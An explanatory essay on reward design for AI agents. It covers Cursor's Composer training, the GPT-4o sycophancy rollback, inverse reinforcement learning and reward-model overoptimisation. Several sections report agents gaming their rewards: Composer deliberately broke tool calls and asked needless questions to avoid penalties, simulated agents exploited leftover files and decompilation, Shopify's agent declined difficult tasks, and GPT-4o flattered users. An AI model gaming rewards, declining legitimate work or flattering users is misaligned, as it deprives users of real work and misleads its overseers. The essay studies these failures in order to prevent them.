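Cursor has not published the values it used, but a simple version shows why this paid off. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a dropped run counts as 0. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, the average reward for an honest attempt is

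$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

This is below 0 whenever $p$ is below one half. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average and a broken call earns 0, so the agent can expect more reward from breaking the call.

A dropped run can be counted as 0 even though the training program never receives it. Each penalty for an honest failure makes honest attempts at similar tasks less likely, so the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely. Broken calls are never penalized, so nothing offsets that increase.

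The threshold can be higher than one half. Many training methods subtract an average score from each reward, so dropping a run has the same effect as giving it an average reward. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of the requests that remain in the data, so the average reward is 0.6. A task with a 70% chance of success has an average reward of only 0.4, so training discourages honest attempts at it. The agent does better by making a broken call on any task with a chance of success below 80%. GRPO would largely avoid this, but it needs several attempts at each request.

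Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt can never do worse on average. With a milder penalty, breaking the call would still score better on the hardest tasks. At −0.5, for example, these would be tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

The underlying problem is missing-data bias. Dropping records does no harm if the reason they are missing is unrelated to the result. If a network fault breaks 2% of calls at random, the company can safely drop those runs, and a penalty would only add noise. Composer's broken calls were different because the agent could influence which runs went missing. A company therefore needs to know why a call failed. Heule and Katz already sort tool errors by cause for monitoring, with separate categories for invalid arguments and outages at outside suppliers.

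Runs that exceed the maximum length raise the same problem. Some researchers drop these runs from training, and according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), one group found that this made the model's outputs grow too quickly. Based on the sum above, this may be because an agent about to fail can avoid the penalty by continuing until it runs out of space. Other researchers had mixed results. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from dropping such runs and kept them in the data.

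### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Shopify's agent had similarly learned to decline difficult tasks.

This exploit is harder to repair because asking a question is often the right choice. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. A user asks Composer to "clean up the login page", and it has a 40% chance of guessing what they mean. Editing immediately earns −0.2 on average. If the answer to a question raises the chance to 90%, asking before editing earns 0.8 on average, and the user is more likely to get what they wanted.

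Suppose the request is perfectly clear but difficult, so an edit has a 40% chance of success whether or not the user answers a question first. Asking doesn't help, but it still earns 0, which is more than the −0.2 expected from an edit. After the user replies, another question again earns more than an edit. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, which they don't explain. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

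Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised. It has not published the new formula. One option would be a small penalty for each question, but somebody would have to choose its size. At 0.1, the agent would still ask a pointless question rather than attempt the difficult edit above, while at 1.5 it would guess at the login page instead of asking. A stable editing rate doesn't prove that the balance is right, because the agent could still ask too many questions on difficult requests and too few on vague ones.

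Cursor's earlier work on autocomplete shows that a reward of 0 for doing nothing can be useful. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of the reward for Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next change. An accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The same calculation applies to the broken calls, but here the designers chose the threshold on purpose because bad suggestions distract people.

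The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the suggestions that disappeared were mainly ones users would have rejected. Withholding a suggestion does little harm in Tab, where the user hasn't asked for one, but a programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug still needs it fixed.

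Cursor still had to design some rewards by hand, even with real-time RL. During simulated training for Composer 2, engineers watched for unwanted behaviour and sometimes added rewards to correct it. For instance, the model left long chains of reasoning in code comments and stopped using any tool except the terminal. The engineers also penalised it for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

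### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time RL increases the risk of reward hacking, because an agent can exploit any part of the system that collects and processes users' reactions. But they argue that hacking is more likely to be detected than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will notice when it isn't done, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the system.

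The contrast with simulations is too strong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two hacks in simulated tasks where the agent had to rebuild features that had been removed from a program. In one, the agent recovered the form of a deleted function from a file left over from a type checker. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both hacks with monitoring tools, and monitoring, not users' reactions in the reward, is also how it caught the excessive questions in real-time RL. The broken calls could not have shown up in the reward, because Cursor was discarding those runs.

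Users will complain about a visible failure such as a crash, but they may keep an edit because they are in a hurry or can't judge it. A sponsored note in *How Cursor Shipped its Coding Agent to Production* gives some results from a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Only 48% said they always check AI-generated code before committing it, and 61% agreed that such code often looks correct but isn't reliable. Sonar benefits from this finding, but even a much smaller problem would affect the reward. An edit with a hidden security hole counts as a success if nobody finds the hole before the reward is calculated, and a good edit counts as a failure if the user deletes it because the plan has changed.

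The person who accepts the code may also have different goals from the company. A programmer with a deadline that afternoon may accept a quick fix that colleagues will have to replace next year.

Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. This is true, but their argument depends on the reward meeting that condition, and a reward that did would have no loopholes to exploit. Both of Composer's exploits arose because the reward did not meet it. Users' behaviour alone can't establish what they want, for reasons that go beyond careless reviewing.

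The best part of the argument is that Cursor can release a new version within hours, so a known exploit need not stay in the product for long. But someone has to notice the exploit first, and users have to work with the flawed version until it is fixed.

### When users preferred the worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, and users' approval helped to hide the problem. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

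In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

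A new reward can do this through misweighting, even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If ratings count half as much as the primary reward, the honest answer scores higher, 1.05 to 1.0. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3.

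The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests before release, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

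The A/B test was unlikely to show whether the new reward encouraged flattery, because OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, the flattering model does well both in training and in the test. Cursor's test has the same weakness if its measures resemble its reward.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Real users therefore helped expose the failure within days, which supports part of Cursor's argument, but only after the release had reached everyone, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

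It's unclear how much of the failure came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Code also differs from much conversation in that users can test it by running it, however flattering the agent's explanation is. The comparison is closest for qualities that programmers can't judge right away, such as security or ease of maintenance.

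OpenAI responded by giving more weight to people's judgement. It said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good, and would add tests for sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. For a coding agent, that might mean checking whether an edit is still in use after a month, but that reward would arrive too late to be of much use in a five-hour cycle.

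### Longer tasks, fewer judgements

When Jackson and colleagues described the method, most of Composer's tasks were still short, so users usually responded to an edit within an hour. The researchers expected agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Agents have since moved in that direction. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says the model's training gave more weight to problems that take many hours.

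A programmer who used to judge 20 small edits a day might then judge two large pieces of work. Jackson and colleagues expect these judgements to be clearer, because the user evaluates a complete result. This is plausible for a feature that either works or doesn't, and the user can also notice when several reasonable edits don't fit together. But the user has much more to check, and may miss more flaws as a result.

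It is also hard to tell from a single judgement which of several hundred turns was at fault. In its account of simulated training for Composer 2.5, Cursor describes a partial remedy. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, into the record just before the mistake. With the hint, the model gives the wrong call a lower probability and a valid call a higher one. Cursor then trains the model towards these probabilities when the hint is absent, for that turn only.

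This works well when a program can recognise the mistake, as it can with a missing tool. It helps less when the agent chooses a poor design in its third turn and the user rejects the result six hours later, because somebody would first have to trace the rejection back to that choice.

Long tasks also outlast the training cycle. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new model every five, the user is judging a model that Cursor has already replaced. Training on that judgment brings back the problem of outdated data, while waiting for it slows the cycle. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle as tasks get longer, which would also give it fewer chances to correct a faulty reward.

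## Why the same records fit many different rewards

Suppose a company has records of two attempts to diagnose the same outage. In run A, the agent checks the alert, queries the database and names the right cause. In run B, it checks the alert, restarts a server and names the wrong cause. An engineer ranks A above B, and the company tries to infer a reward from this ranking, as IBM did with its own records.

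One possible reward gives 1 for naming the right cause, and another gives 1 for every database query. Under both, run A earns 1 and run B earns 0. Both rewards have a loss of 0.31 under the loss function IBM used, so they fit the ranking equally well. But an agent trained on the query reward could earn 1,000 by querying the database a thousand times without naming a cause.

We can distinguish between these rewards with another run. In run C, the agent checks the alert, queries the database twice and names the wrong cause, and the engineer ranks this run below A.

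| Reward | A | B | C | Loss for A above B | Loss for A above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the right cause | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 per query | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 per query, 2 per restart, 2 for the right cause | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Run C counts against the query reward, but the reward in the last row fits all three runs as well as the sensible one does, and an agent trained on it would learn to keep restarting servers. Exposing this flaw takes another run, such as one with two restarts and a wrong diagnosis, which would score 4, more than run A. This example has only three unknown values, while IBM's name-based design can have billions of states.

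The most informative runs are the least likely to be in a company's records. For example, few agents query a database a thousand times until training has rewarded them for it. More records of ordinary work would mostly repeat the comparison between A and B.

In this example, the right extra runs would solve the problem. Other ambiguities remain however many records a company collects.

### What unlimited records would leave open

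Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make an observed behaviour optimal. They assumed that the demonstrator always takes the best action and that the reward depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on their paper, derives the condition that such a reward must meet. For every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

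$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^*)\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the demonstrator took, $P$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ next, and $V(s')$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from there. If the reward is zero everywhere, $V$ is zero everywhere and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which always holds. A reward of zero is therefore consistent with any behaviour, including that of an engineer who never acts on the alert.

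According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the demonstrator outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out the all-zero reward, but the records don't show that the reward with the largest margin is the true one. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, but a ranking still allows the reward for endless restarts.

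*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out, for different kinds of data, which changes to a reward would leave the data the same. Many of these changes are potential-based additions, which Ng, Harada and Russell had shown do not alter the best behaviour.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
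|---|---|
| Choices of a demonstrator who is always right | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices of a demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential-based additions; moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| The exact total reward of each attempt | Potential-based additions with a potential of 0 at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Potential-based additions with the same potential at every start |
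| Error-free rankings of whole attempts | At least the same additions, and multiplying the reward by a positive number |

Records of attempts also provide no information about the reward in situations that no attempt can reach. These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people or judges produced the data, so a real company will learn less about the reward than the table shows.

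Noisy comparisons can provide more information about rewards than perfect rankings, because the gap in value between two answers affects how often graders disagree. Suppose engineers value the exact cause at 1, the right service at 0.9 and a wrong answer at 0. A perfect ranking puts the exact cause first every time, and it would do the same if the right service were worth only 0.5. Under the formula in IBM's loss, noisy graders would prefer the exact cause to the right service in about 52% of comparisons if the service is worth 0.9, and in about 62% if it is worth 0.5. The size of the gap matters when an agent has to decide whether to risk a wrong answer by trying to name the exact cause.

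IBM's method gives up this information, because it uses only the order of its judge's scores.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour are equally good for training. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied, though not error-free rankings, contain enough information to find the best behaviour in the environment the data came from. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a company that only wants to imitate its staff doesn't need to know their true goals, as long as the inferred reward helps it imitate them.

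Rewards that fit the same records can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose engineers work on a test system where 90% of restarts succeed. A sensible reward gives 1 for a successful restart and 0 for a failed one. A perverse reward gives 0 for a successful restart and 9 for a failed one. Both average 0.9 per restart, so an engineer would restart servers equally often under either reward. On the live system, only half of restarts succeed. The sensible reward now averages 0.5 per restart and the perverse one 4.5, so an agent trained on the perverse reward would restart servers all the time.

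Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action has different effects in two environments, a reward that fits the demonstrator's choices in one can assign the action any average value in the other. The proof requires a reward that depends on an action's result, whereas IBM's depends only on the state and the action. Ranked records also help, because an engineer would rank a run with a failed restart below one with a successful restart, which would rule out the perverse reward. But a company that infers a reward from its staff's choices in a simulator has no guarantee that the reward will work on live systems.

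### Why a constant per turn matters

Adding the same number to the reward for every turn is harmless if attempts never end. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats such a constant as a special case of a potential-based addition. If the potential is $k$ in every state, every turn's reward changes by the same amount, $\gamma k - k$.

An outage diagnosis ends, however, so the potential must be zero at the end and the constant no longer qualifies. Adding it changes each attempt's total reward by the constant times the number of turns. Suppose a right diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If every turn also earns 0.1, a right diagnosis after 5 turns earns 1.5 and a wrong one after 20 turns earns 2. A small positive constant therefore encourages stalling, and a penalty per turn can encourage guessing.

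When a reward is learned from rankings, comparing excerpts of equal length, as Brown and colleagues mostly did, keeps length from distorting the reward. But it cannot determine the constant, which adds the same amount to both excerpts. Whole attempts of different lengths do contain information about the constant, but if the better attempts also tend to be shorter, the learned reward may reflect brevity when it should reflect good choices. A company can avoid the problem by making every attempt last the same number of turns, or it can set the constant by hand, with the usual risk of choosing wrong weights.

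### Goals and errors

All the results so far assume some known relationship between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the relationship is unknown as well. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which covers all the person's skills, habits and biases and turns the reward into behaviour:

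$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it. If an engineer always restarts a failing service before reading its logs, at least five explanations fit her behaviour.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To find the cause quickly | Sensibly, except for a habit of restarting too early |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
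| To avoid exactly what she does | By always picking the worst option |
| To keep the cause hidden | Like the engineer in the first row, but with the aim reversed |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. They add that whatever an agent then does, it loses at least half of the most it could lose under some possible reward. Watching the engineer in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because each explanation can cover the new situations too.

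Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which reward is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. The fixed routine, the wish to do exactly what the engineer does and the wish to avoid it all have programs close to the shortest possible, because they need little more than a description of her behaviour. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the explanation that she wants to hide the cause is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to find it.

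These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is usually more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the engineer's biases in detail. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational.

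A company knows that its engineers don't try to prolong outages, but the theorem shows that this knowledge has to come from outside the records. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, and they think people rely on many such assumptions when they judge one another. Absurd explanations are easy to exclude, but it is much harder to decide whether an early restart is a bad habit or a sensible way to get the shop running again before looking for the cause.

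Ranking the records adds the normative assumption that the higher-ranked diagnosis is better. IBM's method therefore has to assume that its judge was competent, but not that its agents were. If the judge ranks longer lists of suspects higher, the ranking cannot show whether the company wants long lists or the judge is biased toward them.

### When the model of the staff is wrong

Researchers choose a simple model of the demonstrator and hope that it is close enough. In 2022, Skalse and Abate examined how much error the usual models tolerate. A model in which the demonstrator always takes the best action tolerates none. A noisy model, in which the demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often, still identifies the best actions if the demonstrator takes them more often than any others, whatever the pattern of mistakes. But it ranks all behaviours correctly only if it is wrong about nothing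 except the overall amount of noise.

This matters when staff cut corners. If 60% of engineers read the logs first and 40% restart the service, the noisy model correctly ranks reading the logs higher. If pressure to close incidents raises the share who restart to 60%, the model ranks restarting higher, and more records increase the probability it assigns to that wrong ranking.

When people work under quotas, an algorithm can also infer the wrong reward by misjudging how far ahead they plan. Suppose a support worker gains 1 towards a daily quota by closing a ticket early, but the annoyed customer will call back the next day, which loses the company 3. A worker who thinks only about today's quota closes the ticket. An algorithm that assumes he cares about tomorrow as much as today will infer that a callback loses the company less than 1.

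Even a small error of this kind in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all behaviours in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

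To see why, suppose an algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.99. A potential-based addition with a potential of 1,000 in some state has no effect on behaviour, so the inferred reward may contain it. If the company then trains its agent with a discount factor of 0.98, the addition no longer cancels:

$$0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[0.98\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in square brackets is harmless under the new discount factor. The remainder adds 10 every time the agent reaches that state, which may be far more than the reward for a correct diagnosis.

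This is a worst case. An algorithm that favors small rewards would be unlikely to include a potential of 1,000, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. The restriction helps only if it still allows the true reward. The theorem therefore rules out the argument that a nearly correct model must give a nearly correct reward, but it doesn't show that a typical estimate is bad.

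Another theorem in the same paper gives the same result for mistaken beliefs about how the environment works. If engineers wrongly believe restarts usually fix a fault, they will restart often. An algorithm that uses the true, lower success rate may infer that the engineers value restarts for their own sake.

Procedures that limit what staff can do cause a related error. Suppose support workers need a manager's approval for refunds above $100 and usually offer a voucher instead. If an algorithm's model leaves out the approval rule, it will infer that vouchers are better. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan which found that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward. Staff also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error assumed fixed behaviour,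 so they could treat a new employee's early errors as preferences.

Missing records can mislead even a good model. Suppose engineers restart a server first in 400 outages, because the procedure requires it, and solve 80 of them. In another 100 outages they query the database first and solve 60. If the company keeps only the records of solved outages, 80 of the remaining 140 begin with a restart. Restarting looks like the usual choice of successful engineers, although it worked 20% of the time and querying worked 60% of the time. Contrastive IRL could use the failed runs to correct this, but only if the company has kept them.

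### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The most popular reply to the ambiguity is maximum causal entropy IRL, according to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that people pursue reward but otherwise behave as randomly as possible. The probability of an action then depends on its value:

$$P(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

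Here $Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including future rewards and a bonus for keeping later choices random. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. A reward of zero everywhere would now predict that engineers choose at random, so ordinary records can rule it out. If engineers query the database in 90% of cases and restart a server in 10%, and $\alpha$ is 1, the value of querying must be higher than the value of restarting by log 9, or about 2.2.

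The method gets this extra information from its assumption that serious mistakes are rare. If a procedure requires engineers to restart in 90% of cases, the method will infer that restarting is worth 2.2 more. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if the assumption is correct, expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential-based addition. The inferred reward may therefore still fail in a new environment.

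Observing people in several environments can remove some of this ambiguity. On a system where half of restarts fail, an engineer who wanted successful restarts would restart less often than before, and one who wanted failures would restart more often. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that observing sufficiently different environments guarantees recovering a reward that transfers to new ones, even if it doesn't identify the reward completely. A company could compare support calls before and after it lifts a quota. If the calls become longer, the quota was probably keeping them short.

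This approach assumes that people's goals and ways of making mistakes stay the same while their circumstances change. It therefore doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, which can fit every environment. It also needs varied circumstances, and IBM's 12 training outages may not differ enough, especially if they come from similar applications.

A company can also ask experts to compare two runs. Suppose it considers the reward for the right cause and the reward for queries equally likely. Under both rewards, an expert will prefer A to B with a probability of 0.73, so a thousand answers about that pair would leave the odds at one to one. The probability that an expert will prefer A to C is 0.73 under the reward for the right cause and 0.27 under the reward for queries. Each answer in favour of A therefore multiplies the odds for the right-cause reward by about 2.7, and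 five such answers, if independent, raise them to 148 to 1.

Choosing the question well therefore helps more than collecting many answers, and a company can construct run C instead of waiting for an agent to produce it. But the algorithm can only choose questions that distinguish between the rewards it has been given. If neither candidate reward includes restarts, none of its questions will test for them. The experts also have to know the answer, and their errors have to be independent, because five engineers who learned the same bad habit give little more evidence than one.

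### A designed reward as evidence

A hand-written reward is also a kind of record, because somebody chose it for a reason. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

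$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w,\tilde M\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ are the true weights and $\tilde M$ is the environment in which the designer developed the reward. The features $\phi(\xi)$ describe a trajectory $\xi$, for example by counting correct diagnoses, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The algorithm infers a range of plausible true weights from the written ones.

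Suppose designers develop the outage agent's reward on a test system with its own log store. The reward gives 1 for the right cause and omits load on the shared log store, because the test system doesn't use it. The designers would have written the same reward whether the true penalty for overloading the shared store was 0 or 1. On the live system, a huge search always finds the right cause but overloads the store, so it is worth 1 if the penalty is 0 and 0 if the penalty is 1. A narrower search is right 80% of the time and doesn't overload the store, so it is worth 0.8 under either penalty. An agent that takes the written reward literally picks the huge search, while one that prepares for the worst plausible reward picks the narrower search, because its worst-case value is 0.8 rather than 0.

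Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small maps where a robot had to reach a target and preferably stay off the grass. The training map contained no lava, but 5% of the test map was lava, and the written reward did not account for it. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case entered the lava less often than those that followed the written reward literally. They also did so when they had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers for each square. The advantage was smaller when a program first classified each square as one of the familiar types, because the program could misclassify lava as the target.

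The drawback of the method's caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". An outage agent might similarly avoid a new tracing tool that would solve the case in one turn. The researchers therefore expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar procedure in which the system asks about the states it is most uncertain about.

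Inverse reward design also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern. The researchers tested it only on rewards that were weighted sums of features and left studies with human designers for future work. Booth and colleagues' grid study gives some reason to doubt that errors are random, because most participants made the same mistake of rating states one by one.

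Shared mistakes are a particular problem for a later version of the method. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, which is easier than writing one that works in all of them. The algorithm then combines these rewards as independent evidence about the true reward. A company could write one simple reward for database outages and another for network outages. But if the designer forgets about the shared log store in all of them, ten rewards provide no more evidence about it than one.

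## What happens when an agent is optimised against a learned reward

A learned reward can rank nearly all of a company's recorded runs correctly and still train a bad agent. The recorded runs come from agents that were not yet pursuing this reward, and training on it changes what the agent does. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data. On those outputs, superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

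### One overvalued action

Suppose engineers rank 1,000 pairs of outage runs. They value a correct diagnosis at 1 and a wrong one at 0. In ten of the 2,000 runs, each in a different pair, an agent reversed every change from the past week and took the shop offline. The engineers value those runs at −5. The learned reward matches their values on every other run but gives a mass rollback 2, perhaps because small rollbacks often went well. It therefore misorders ten pairs and is 99% accurate. It would probably be about as accurate on new pairs from the same agents.

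An agent trained on this reward for long enough will reverse everything in every outage, because no other action earns a reward of 2. The table assumes the original agent was right in 60% of its other runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a mass rollback | 0.5% | 100% |
| Average learned reward | 0.61 | 2 |
| Average true value | 0.57 | −5 |

The regret, which is the true value lost compared with the best possible behaviour, is 1 − (−5) = 6. Yet the reward's average error on the records was only 0.035, an error of 7 in 0.5% of the runs. In general, if the average error is $\varepsilon$ and action $a$ makes up a share $d(a)$ of the records, the only guarantee for that action is

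$$|\hat r(a)-r(a)|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{d(a)}$$

For the rollback, this gives 0.035 / 0.005 = 7. For an action that occurs once in 100,000 runs, the same average error allows an error of up to 3,500, and for an action that never occurs, the error has no limit. A low prediction error therefore guarantees low regret only if the records contain enough examples of every action the trained agent might learn to choose.

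### The true score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary requests, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained GPT-3 models on the smaller models' rewards. During this training, the larger model's score for their answers first rose and later fell.

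They tracked how far each model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the original model's. If we treat the mass rollback as a single answer, raising it from 0.5% to 100% gives a divergence of log 200, or 5.3, and a distance $d$ of 2.3. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true score closely followed the curve

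$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the learned reward. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the peak is a gain of 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, and at a distance of 7.4 the gain has vanished. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

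Random noise alone probably doesn't explain the fall in true reward. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, training would keep raising the true reward, but by less than the learned reward. If the true reward and the noise varied equally, for example, half of each gain in learned reward would be a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore mainly blame the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers.

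### Features that merely accompany success

A learned reward can make such mistakes even with plenty of data if it relies on a feature that accompanies success in the records but doesn't cause it, a problem called causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each task, they ranked 52,326 pairs of trajectories by a known true reward and trained a network on the rankings with the same kind of loss as IBM. They then trained robots on the learned reward and, for comparison, on the true one.

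| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding records, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon's position minus the mouth's position shrank towards zero as the robot did better. The network learned to give more reward for smaller values, and therefore even more for negative ones, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement had been weakly correlated with high reward, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. The learned rewards scored these behaviours above those of the successful robots, so the fault was in the rewards rather than in the training that followed.

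Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. This could not help with feeding, because the reward needs the misleading input, the distance to the mouth. Leaving out a relevant input did more damage. When the reward network had no information about the food, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. IBM's learned reward has a similar gap, since its only inputs are components and their states, while the judge that produced the rankings read the full diagnosis.

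Accuracy on held-out pairs was consistently a poor predictor of how well the trained agent performed. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues found that a robot trained on a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy performed worse than one trained on a reward with 98.5%.

For coding agents, the length of an attempt can distort a learned reward. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a test in which a language model scored unfinished attempts at 500 software problems. The model gave longer attempts higher scores, and its predictions of success became less accurate as the attempts got longer. An agent trained on such scores could increase its reward just by working longer.

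### Why the agent gets better first

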